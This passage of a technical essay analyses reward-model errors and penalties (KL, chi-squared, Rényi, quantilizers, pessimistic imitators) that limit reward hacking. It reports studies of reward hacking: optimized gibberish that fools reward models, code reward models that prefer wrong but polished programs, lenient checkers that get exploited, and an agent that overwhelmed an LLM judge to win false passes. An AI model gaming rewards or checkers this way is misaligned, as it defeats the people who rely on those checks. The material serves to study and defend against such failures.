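One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which takes the k highest scores, divides each by the next-highest score below that group, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^a, the result is about 1/a, whatever the value of k. That gives 0.5 for the Pareto distribution with 1/x² and 0.33 for the one with 1/x³. For a light-tailed distribution, the estimate keeps shrinking toward zero as one limits it to more extreme scores.

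Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal and the Hill estimate never settled, so there was no sign of a heavy tail. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range.

A value of 0.20 corresponds to a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x⁵, but an exponential distribution with mean 1 produces very similar values in a sample of this size.

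| Top scores used, out of 30,000 | Hill estimate, power law 1/x⁵ | Hill estimate, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The two columns differ clearly only in the last row, where ten scores are too few for a reliable estimate. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the same estimator, describes this trade-off between bias and noise. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, a drawback noted in *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026). This is a problem for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to the exponential scores would lower the estimate in the third row from 0.15 to 0.06.

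Other estimators avoid the problem with the zero point but still need a lot of data. One fits a curve to all scores above a threshold. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives this estimator a standard error of 0.12 with 100 such scores and a true tail-shape value of 0.20, so it could barely distinguish a heavy tail from an exponential one.

Sampling can also miss rare errors. An error that occurs in fewer than one in 5,000 of Llama's texts could be absent from a sample of 16,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings, using a method that repeatedly substitutes tokens to raise Starling's score.

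The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary texts averaged −0.33. Llama's probability of writing that string was about e^−1340. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, and its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. (The printed calculation has a sign error, but 0.026 is correct for an average of −0.33.) Best-of-N reaches the same divergence at about 1.7 million samples, and if scores are normally distributed, the best sample would score about five standard deviations above average. A string as improbable as Llama's would have to score more than 1,000 to raise average reward by one point per nat.

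Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards are consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who artificially amplified reward tails to study the effect, likewise say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. This conclusion seems reasonable for ordinary text but is much weaker for unusual text, because Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the possible strings, and only for one model.

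### Why true reward falls anyway

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility would not produce the decline in Gao's experiments, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between the error and true utility. They suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are independent of human preferences, so that an overrated answer would be no worse than average.

Gao and colleagues had similarly attributed most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because independent normal noise only slows the rise in gold reward. For example, if longer answers are nearly always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. The error is then largest for the most padded answers, and it need not be heavy-tailed.

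Those experiments don't directly support either explanation, because Gao and colleagues measured the decline but did not isolate its cause. Their gold reward also came from another reward model, so a mistake shared by both models would not have shown up.

### Failures in code generation

Tasks with checkable answers let researchers compare a reward model's scores with whether the responses are correct. Gui and colleagues did this in October 2026, using a public dataset in which four chatbots each responded to every prompt 32 times. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions), for a total of 65 pairings of task and reward model.

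Each pairing's tail excess is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the responses the reward model scores highest are correct less often than responses picked at random. Six pairings had a negative tail excess, all in Python programming.

| Reward model | Best number of samples | Correctness lost by best-of-32, in percentage points | Rank accuracy |
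|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 | 45% |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 | 39% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 | 48% |
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 | 54% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 | 46% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 | 51% |

The losses compare best-of-32 with the best number of samples. Rank accuracy measures how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and 50 percent is chance. For four of the models, the best number of samples was one, which means not using the reward model at all. All four had a rank accuracy below 50 percent, so they tended to score wrong programs above correct ones throughout the range, not just in the tail. After a correction for testing many pairings, the evidence remained strong for InternLM2-7B, Starling, Nemotron and Eurus, but not for the other two.

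The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, define the requested function, and include documentation and explanatory text. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that the reward models had learned to reward code that looks good rather than code that works.

The tail excess also depended on the reference model. For Eurus, it was +13 percentage points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, so a developer who tested Eurus with one chatbot could reach the wrong conclusion about using it with another.

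In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues used four reward models to choose among 256 answers to each mathematics problem. There was no statistically supported decline in correctness when the models received each question and answer in the usual format. With one model, correctness fell by 6 points between 4 samples and 256 when the model received only the answer, formatted as if a user had written it. The decline nearly disappeared when the researchers restored the usual format but still left out the question, so the unfamiliar format probably caused at least part of it.

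### A light-tailed model that still fails

Both papers identify the Starling model in the table as Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the model that Kwa and colleagues tested. A reward model can therefore have scores that look light-tailed and still make a system worse as soon as anyone selects on them. Best-of-32 sampling moves the system only about 2.5 nats from the reference model.

The two findings are compatible because Kwa and colleagues studied the distribution of the scores, while Gui and colleagues compared the scores with correctness. Kwa and colleagues tested chat text and random tokens, not programs, so Starling's scores for code could in principle have a different tail. But a different tail would not explain the failure, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

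A KL penalty would probably not have helped either. For small departures from β, the change in true utility is proportional to the covariance between proxy reward and true utility. If wrong programs score higher on average, that covariance is negative, so even a small step away from β makes the programs worse.

Gui and colleagues also tested how well different measurements predict failure. They split the data in half, used one half to choose the best number of samples, and checked on the other half whether stopping there helped. It clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases, which they counted as failures. The table gives each measurement's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen non-failure, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

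| Measurement | Needs correct answers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 |
| Rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores | No | 0.355 |

The spread of the scores did no better than chance (95 percent interval 0.133 to 0.589). Spread differs from the tail shape that Kwa and colleagues estimated, but both are computed from the scores alone, so neither measures whether the top answers are good. Tail excess was not clearly better than rank accuracy. With so few failures, nearly all in one task, it is too early to rely on the exact figures, but the case for checking high-scoring answers against the truth is strong.

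### Nonsense that earns extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues' search found no string with an extreme reward, but a later search on newer reward models found one. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. Their method, TOMPA, passed the language model's output through a fixed scrambling of tokens, so the reward model received nonsense text.

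Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

| Input to the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Optimized nonsense, first scrambling | 33.6 |
| Optimized nonsense, second scrambling | 43.8 |

With the second scrambling, all 800 nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On another reward model, more than 90 percent did so with either scrambling. Random tokens scored far below real answers, so the reward models did not give high scores to all nonsense. The high scores came from particular patterns that only optimization found. A test with random strings, like part of Kwa and colleagues' study, could therefore miss this flaw.

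These errors are large, but they are not evidence of a heavy tail, because a reward model with light tails or a firm ceiling can also score nonsense above every real answer. For a typical prompt, the eight responses with the second scrambling scored between about 42.8 and 44.5, which looks more like a plateau than a distribution with ever larger extremes.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no KL penalty, and an ordinary one would penalize such strings heavily. The best string in Kwa and colleagues' search added about 10 nats of KL divergence per token. At that rate, a response of 2,048 tokens would add about 20,000 nats and score 26 points higher than a GPT-5 answer, so the gain would exceed the penalty only if the penalty weight λ were below about 0.0013. Repeated fragments would add fewer nats per token, so the true threshold is probably higher. Some recent training recipes set λ to 0.001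 or drop the penalty, although their rewards usually come from rules rather than a learned model.

The token attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues, which adapted TOMPA, included a KL penalty, and the reward model's scores still developed a thicker upper tail. But the attacker and reward model used different vocabularies, so the penalty kept the attacker close to its usual output in its own vocabulary while the same token numbers stood for different text in the reward model's. In ordinary training both models process the same text, so this result doesn't show that a KL penalty would let nonsense through there.

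### Pass/fail rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors doesn't apply here, because it requires rare answers with enormous rewards and no answer can earn more than 1. The square-root bound for bounded rewards limits the gain in average reward to √(K/2) for a policy within K nats of β. At 0.0003 nats this limit is 1.2 percentage points, whereas the Pareto error allowed a gain of 15 at the same divergence.

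Such a reward can still be wrong, because the checker may pass bad answers. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so false passes make up the same share of passing answers as they did under β. That share depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Suppose β produces a false pass once in 1,000 tries. After strong optimization, false passes make up 0.2 percent of answers if β solves the problem half the time, 9 percent if it solves the problem once in 100 tries, and 91 percent if it does so once in 10,000.

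A limit on reward also does not limit harm. As λ approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes β restricted to passing answers. This is a quantilizer with q equal to β's pass rate, so in the hardest of the three cases its guarantee allows up to about 900 times β's expected harm. The reward has a fixed maximum only if the agent gets one verdict per task. If the agent instead earns a point for every test it passes in a long session, the maximum grows with the number of tests.

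Without a KL penalty, the objective gives a correct answer and a false pass the same value, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. One example uses the simplified model in which each output has its own parameter, with only three outputs: a correct answer, a cheat that also passes, and a failure. The cheat starts out twice as likely as the correct answer.

| Stage of training | Correct | Cheat | Failure |
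|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Average reward 0.5 | 7% | 43% | 50% |
| Average reward 0.99 | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Limit with a vanishing KL penalty | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Although the reward never exceeds 1, correctness rises and then falls, as in Gao's curves. This happens because training reinforces common outputs faster than rare ones. If the correct answer had started out twice as likely as the cheat, training would have eliminated the cheat instead.

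*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied the same question in language models. It notes that one account of this kind of training predicts that a model merely inherits false passes, but that real training updates parameters shared by many prompts, often with little or no KL penalty. Its checker accepted the correct answer and certain wrong strings, and the researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string at a fixed overall rate of false passes. Sharing could either suppress or amplify the cheating. Amplification makes sense because every prompt reinforces a string that passes everywhere, while the correct answers differ. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a more theoretical study, derives the conditions under which the checker's reward rises while correctness falls, and produces such failures in simple simulated tasks.

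Other experiments tested the effects of flawed checkers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools. Search and simple reinforcement learning exploited these bugs, producing behavior with high reward and low correctness. The paper recommends testing a checker on many unusual inputs before training on it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. With one overly lenient checker, the model earned less true reward than a model trained on the exact checker in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient checker did even more damage.

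At least one such failure arose by accident. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes using the benchmark's checker as a reward for reinforcement learning. Part of that checker was a language model acting as a judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. After a check on output style was added, the agent no longer hacked the reward in follow-up experiments.

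## Penalties that charge more for rare, extreme deviations

KL divergence is vulnerable to heavy tails because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows very slowly. An obvious repair is to charge for the ratio itself. Write w(a) = π(a)/β(a) for the density ratio of an action. There are three main alternatives:

- The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖β) = E_π[w] − 1, averages the ratio instead of its logarithm.
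- The Rényi divergence of order α, D_α(π‖β) = ln E_π[w^(α−1)] / (α − 1) with α above 1, averages a power of the ratio and converts the result to nats.
- A hard cap requires w(a) ≤ 1/q for every action. A quantilizer obeys this cap by construction, and best-of-N obeys a cap of N.

All of these penalties belong to one family, the Rényi divergences D_α, which never fall as α rises. D_α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. A limit of 10 nats on D_α therefore gets stricter as α grows, and at α = ∞ it caps every density ratio at e^10, or about 22,000.

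In the earlier Pareto example, the policy makes errors above a threshold t with probability 10/t, and the density ratio for those errors is 10t². The average ratio, and therefore the chi-squared divergence, is about 100t. As the threshold rises from a thousand to a million, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100,000,000.

The next table shows how likely a policy can make a rare event if the divergence in each row is at most 10 nats.

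| Limit of 10 nats on | Event with probability 1 in a million under β | Event with probability 1 in a trillion under β |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76% | 39% |
| Rényi, α = 1.5 | 28% | 0.28% |
| Rényi, α = 2 (χ² of about 22,000) | 15% | 0.015% |
| Rényi, α = 10 | 3.2% | 1.3 in 10 million |
| Largest density ratio | 2.2% | 2.2 in 100 million |

Making the event a million times rarer divides the worst case under the chi-squared limit by a thousand, which puts that limit between the cap and the KL limit.

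### The optimal policies

Each measure leads to a different best policy for a given proxy reward U and requires a different moment of U to be finite under β. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive the results in the Rényi row.

| Measure | Density ratio of the optimal policy | Must be finite under β |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Proportional to e^(U/λ) | E[e^(U/λ)] |
| Rényi, order α | Proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) above a threshold t, zero below it | E[\|U\|^(α/(α−1))] |
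| Chi-squared | Proportional to U − t above a threshold t, zero below it | E[U²] |
| Hard cap | 1/q above a threshold, zero below it | E[\|U\|] |

The exponent 1/(α − 1) is 1 for chi-squared and shrinks toward zero as α grows, which flattens the curve above the threshold. In the limit, the optimal policy is a quantilizer, which does not depend on how far above the threshold an action scores.

The next table uses the earlier example of plans for raising profits, where fraud is very rare under β but has by far the highest proxy reward. All three policies in the table have a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from β.

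| Policy | χ² from β | Chance of fraud | Expected proxy reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal under a KL penalty | 6,000 | 24.5% | 27.3 | 245 |
| Optimal under a chi-squared penalty | 17 | 0.93% | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 9 | 0.01% | 8.0 | 0.1 |

### Proving the chi-squared bound

Let c be any cost with mean m and standard deviation σ under β. The average of w − 1 under β is zero, so subtracting the constant m from c changes nothing:

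E_π[c] − E_β[c] = E_β[(w − 1) c] = E_β[(w − 1)(c − m)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² under β is χ²(π‖β), and the average of (c − m)² is σ². Therefore

E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c] + σ √χ²(π‖β).

This bound resembles σ√(2K), the bound for a KL limit of K nats, but it requires only a finite variance, not light tails. In the Pareto example, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, σ is 0.87. The bound implies that a policy needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 to raise the mean error by 15, whereas an arbitrarily small KL divergence would be enough. The true chi-squared minimum is higher, about 665, because probabilities can't be negative.

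The protection ends when the variance is infinite. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x^1.5, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01 can raise the mean error by 300 by choosing actions with errors above a trillion once in ten billion times. With rarer, larger errors, it can raise the mean without limit. Catastrophic Goodhart is still possible under a chi-squared limit, but it requires a much heavier tail.

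Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives the matching result for Rényi limits. For a cost that is never negative, with s = α/(α − 1),

E_π[c] ≤ e^(D_α/s) (E_β[c^s])^(1/s).

At α = 10, the cost needs only a finite moment of order 1.11. As α goes to infinity, s approaches 1 and the formula becomes the quantilizer's bound.

### A penalty that yields a lower bound on true utility

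Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the right measure because it determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let ε² = E_β[X²] be the reward model's average squared error under β, and let C = 1 + χ²(π‖β). By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average size of the error under π is at most ε√C. For any λ > 0, this is at most λC/2 + ε²/(2λ), so

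E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − (λ/2) C − ε²/(2λ).

The right-hand side is the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty and a constant. A developer who maximizes it is maximizing a lower bound on true utility. Reinforcement learning theorists call this approach pessimism in the face of uncertainty.

The resulting policy therefore can't be much worse than any policy that stays reasonably close to β. For any other policy π\*, with C\* = 1 + χ²(π\*‖β) and λ = ε/√C\*, the optimized policy's true utility is at most 2ε√C\* below that of π\*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no method can do much better in general, since every method falls short by at least a quarter of ε√C\* on some problem.

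If rewards span a range of B, the chi-squared penalty also keeps every density ratio below about 1 + B/λ, whereas under a KL penalty the ratio can reach e^(B/λ). (These researchers define chi-squared as half the quantity used here, which is why λ/2 appears.) For B = 1 and λ = 0.1, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million action that the proxy overrates by 14, with λ = 1, the optimal policy takes the action 15 times in a million under the chi-squared penalty and 55 percent of the time under the KL penalty.

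### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats λ ln w(a) as the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to an answer and fits these rewards to people's preferences. χPO uses λ(w(a) + ln w(a)) instead. In DPO, an extra λ of implicit reward multiplies the density ratio by e, but in χPO it adds only about 1 to a ratio that is already large. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the derivation needs them all to be positive.

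In their simplest example, β takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time. There are also two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and β takes each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The data quite often include neither rare action, so the reward model may confuse the two. The table shows how often the optimal policy then takes the worthless action when n is 1,000.

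| λ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 2.6% |

A policy trained with a KL penalty does fairly well here when λ is near 0.15, taking the safe action 94 percent of the time. That value is hard to find without knowing which rewards are wrong. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a harder problem on which no λ gives DPO good results.

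They tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize forum posts, with GPT-4o comparing its summaries to a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much more robust to a weak penalty and to long training. At the best settings, however, the two methods differ by less than the margin of error. Comparing them at equal λ also favors χPO, because its penalty includes DPO's whole KL penalty plus a chi-squared term, and its models did end up closer to the reference. The results show that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

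### Pessimism without training

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the same penalty when a model answers a question, with no training. Their method has two steps:

1. Draw N answers from β, score them, and find the threshold t at which the average of (U − t)/λ, counting negative values as zero, equals 1.
2. Go through the answers one by one and accept each with a probability proportional to its value of (U − t)/λ, again counting negatives as zero. Return the first one accepted.

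In best-of-N, the number of samples sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimization. In the researchers' method, λ alone sets the strength of optimization, and more samples only bring the result closer to the chi-squared optimum. The researchers prove that the possible loss from reward errors grows with √N under best-of-N but levels off under their method. Even with the best N, best-of-N's shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), compared with order ε for their method. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

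The flatter optimum also makes the method practical, because the method needs roughly B/λ samples, while sampling from the KL optimum in the same way can take e^(B/λ).

They compared the methods on grade-school math problems, with Mistral 7B writing up to 8,192 answers to each. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single random answer.

| Reward model | Pessimistic method | Best-of-8,192 |
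|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +4% | −12% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +25% | +22% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +57% | +58% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +53% | +64% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism turned a loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM, it achieved about a sixth less than best-of-N, even though the researchers reported results for the best λ they tried and did not tune N. On many other combinations of task and model, the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers suspect this is because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case.

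### Proxies that correlate with true utility

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy reward that correlates positively with true utility under the reference policy, but ending up with less true utility than the reference policy had.

Cauchy–Schwarz also gives a guarantee in this setting. Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of U and V under β. Measured in standard deviations, U equals ρ times V plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Applying the chi-squared bound to that remainder gives

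(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) [(gain in U)/σ_U − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²].

With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of one standard deviation in proxy reward guarantees a real improvement if χ² is below 5.3. With a correlation of 0.5, χ² must be below 1.33, and no policy can achieve that gain with χ² below 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, sets the corresponding penalty weight to σ_U√(1 − ρ²), so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty.

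For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, not just which actions they choose in each state. They estimate this divergence with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies. They tested the method on several simulated tasks where reward hacking is known to occur. On every task, penalizing differences in visits produced more true reward than penalizing differences in action choices. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the penalty weight.

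The weakness of this approach is that it requires knowing the correlation. In the fraud example, if honest plans are worth exactly their proxy reward and fraud is worth −1,000, the true correlation is 0.60. But 90 percent of the time, a sample of 10,000 plans from β contains no fraud. The correlation in such a sample is exactly 1, which implies that no penalty is needed.

### Rényi limits and heavy-tailed rewards

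Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards whose chance of lying more than x from their mean falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/s)^θ), up to a factor of two. When θ is below 1, this allows heavy tails in the usual sense. Their Theorem 5.2 limits the gain in proxy reward to

s [2^(1/θ) (D_α + k)^(1/θ) + 2],

where k depends on α and θ. A Rényi limit therefore rules out the unlimited reward that a KL limit permits under such tails.

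The theorem does not cover Pareto or lognormal rewards, because their tails fall too slowly for any θ, but the Hölder bound covers both when the relevant moment is finite. The theorem is also loose for small limits, since it allows a gain of at least 2s even for a policy identical to β, whose gain is zero. A separate result gives exact figures for best-of-N, such as a chi-squared divergence of at most 49 for best-of-100.

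They also compared penalties in their training runs with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. The "gold" reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and then leveled off. They saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead, and when they trained models to attack a reward model with raw token sequences.

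These results are encouraging, but the "gold" reward is another reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so it can overrate the same outputs as the reward model being optimized. Every run in the main comparison also used the same penalty weight, which made the Rényi penalties stricter than the KL penalty as well as differently shaped. The results therefore don't show whether the strictness or the shape prevented the collapse.

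### Adjusting the penalty for each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen argue in *Best-of-Tails* that no fixed penalty suits every prompt. Their method samples several answers, uses the Hill estimator to measure how heavy the tail of their scores is, and chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared accordingly. The penalty comes from the Tsallis family, whose optimal policies have the same truncated power shape as those of the Rényi family. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of models.

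However, *Best-of-Tails* uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that rare answers have enormous scores. *Best-of-Tails* scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, assumes that the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), and calls the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 4, about 32 percent of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with only one in 100 million when κ = 0.25.

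The two notions can conflict. If one answer scores a million and the rest score about 1, scaling by the highest score leaves the others near zero. Under the definition in *Best-of-Tails*, this looks like a light tail, which calls for the more aggressive, KL-like rule. That rule is the wrong choice if the outlier is an error.

Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores did not predict failure, and they doubt that any measure of score shape can predict it reliably. They could not compare their approach directly with *Best-of-Tails* because their dataset lacked the necessary reward scaling. Still, a method based on scores can be used without anyone checking answers first.

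### What stricter penalties give up

A stricter penalty also reduces the benefits of a good reward model. The table shows the highest expected utility a policy can reach under a limit of 10 nats when the proxy is exactly right (U = V).

| Distribution of utility under β | KL | Chi-squared (Rényi, α = 2) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
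| Exponential, mean 1 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 11 |
| Pareto, exceeding x with chance 1/x³ | no limit | 53 | 42 |

The stricter limits sacrifice little utility when utility is light-tailed, but a lot when a few answers are worth vastly more than the rest, as may be true of scientific ideas or investments. If the variable in the table is harm or reward error, the same figures show the worst-case harm or error. A limit on density ratios can't allow unlimited gains from rare successes while ruling out unlimited losses from equally rare disasters, because both depend on how much probability the policy can move to rare outcomes.

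A penalty on large ratios is also harder to measure. In the last row of the Pareto example, nearly all of the chi-squared divergence of 100 million comes from one answer in 100,000. A training batch of 1,000 answers would contain no such answer 99 percent of the time, leaving the estimated penalty close to zero. Quantilizers and best-of-N avoid this problem because their sampling procedures cap the ratio without needing to estimate it.

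### All of them measure distance from β

Every formula here has β in the denominator of the density ratio, so none of these penalties rules out inhuman behavior that β wrongly includes. Suppose β gives a probability of 0.0005 to something people never do. A policy that does it half the time has a chi-squared divergence from β of about 500, and a policy that always does it has one of about 2,000. Both policies are infinitely far from the trusted policy τ by every measure in the family.

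A stricter measure makes an error in β harder to exploit. To keep behavior that exploits the error below 1 percent under a chi-squared limit equivalent to 10 nats, β must give it a probability below about one in 220 million. That is about a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a quantilizer, but developers could perhaps still test it by sampling, which they could never do with a KL limit.

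Unlike KL, the hard cap obeys a triangle inequality. If no action is more than 1,000 times as likely under π as under β, and none is more than 10 times as likely under β as under τ, then none is more than 10,000 times as likely under π as under τ. But ordinary training does not limit the ratio of β to τ, which is infinite for any action that has zero probability under τ but not under β.

The same applies to the Bayesian imitator that gives some weight to reward-seeking "twins" of its hypotheses about people. In the earlier example, the twins hold 2⁻³⁰ of the weight. A chi-squared limit equivalent to 10 nats then lets the optimizer switch to reward-seeking 0.45 percent of the time, which is between the figures for KL and for a cap. But once the limit reaches 21 nats, the optimizer can switch every time under any measure in the family, because the density ratio for the switch is at most 2³⁰.

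## Reference models that withhold probability when unsure

Developers could change the reference model β so that it never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action, rather than measuring distance from β more strictly. Such a model has to underestimate the probability of many ordinary actions, and its probabilities can add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person what to do.

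### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define an imitator of this kind. It weighs hypotheses about people as an ordinary Bayesian imitator does, but it chooses its own actions differently:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
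2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. With the probability left over, it asks a person to act, and it learns from what the person does.

The table applies this rule to three hypotheses about two normal actions and a bad one.

| | Weight | Normal action 1 | Normal action 2 | Bad action | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
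| Hypothesis B | 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis C | 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Ordinary mixture | | 48% | 51% | 1% | never |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

In the ordinary mixture, a weight of one tenth on C is enough to give the bad action some probability. Under the minimum rule, adding a hypothesis can only lower an action's probability. If C is true, the person will sometimes take the bad action when asked, but it will happen 2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if people always acted for themselves.

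With a larger α, the imitator keeps fewer hypotheses. At α = 0.3 it keeps only A and never asks. This would be dangerous if C had a weight of 0.7 and A only 0.1, because the imitator would then keep only C and take the bad action 10 percent of the time.

### Why a limit to this imitator is at least as strict

Write β_α for the pessimistic imitator's probabilities, and suppose that the trusted policy τ is among the hypotheses it keeps. The minimum over a set that includes τ can't exceed τ, so β_α(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action. Therefore

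KL(π‖β_α) = E_π[ln(π(a)/β_α(a))] ≥ E_π[ln(π(a)/τ(a))] = KL(π‖τ).

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator, β_α, as the anchor, which they describe as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They prove that any policy within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the human policy (Theorem 4). If people never take an action, β_α gives it zero probability, and no finite KL limit lets the optimizer take it.

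Because the inequality holds for each action separately, it also restores the quantilizer's bound on harm. If π(a) ≤ β_α(a)/q, then π(a) ≤ τ(a)/q, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm people do, with no extra term for β's mistakes.

All this requires τ to be on the original list and to stay among the kept hypotheses. If τ has prior weight w(τ), the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w(τ). The imitator keeps τ as long as its posterior weight is above α, or equivalently, as long as the reciprocal of that weight is below 1/α. Each time a person acts, this reciprocal is multiplied by β(a)/τ(a), where β is the ordinary mixture. Averaged over what people do, this factor is at most 1, so the reciprocal does not rise on average. It starts at 1/w(τ), so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w(τ).

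If τ starts with a weight of one in a million, α = 10⁻⁸ keeps it with 99 percent probability. In the three-hypothesis example, α = 0.05 would be much too large, because if C were true, it could still drop out with a probability of up to 50 percent.

The minimum rule also prevents the "twins", the hypotheses that people will start seeking reward after some unprecedented event, from raising the probability of reward-seeking above what τ gives it. If α is small enough for the imitator to keep the twins, they disagree with their originals as soon as the event happens. The minimum then falls to nearly zero for every action, and the imitator asks for help. One ordinary response from a person then eliminates any twin that gave that response zero probability.

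### How often it asks for help

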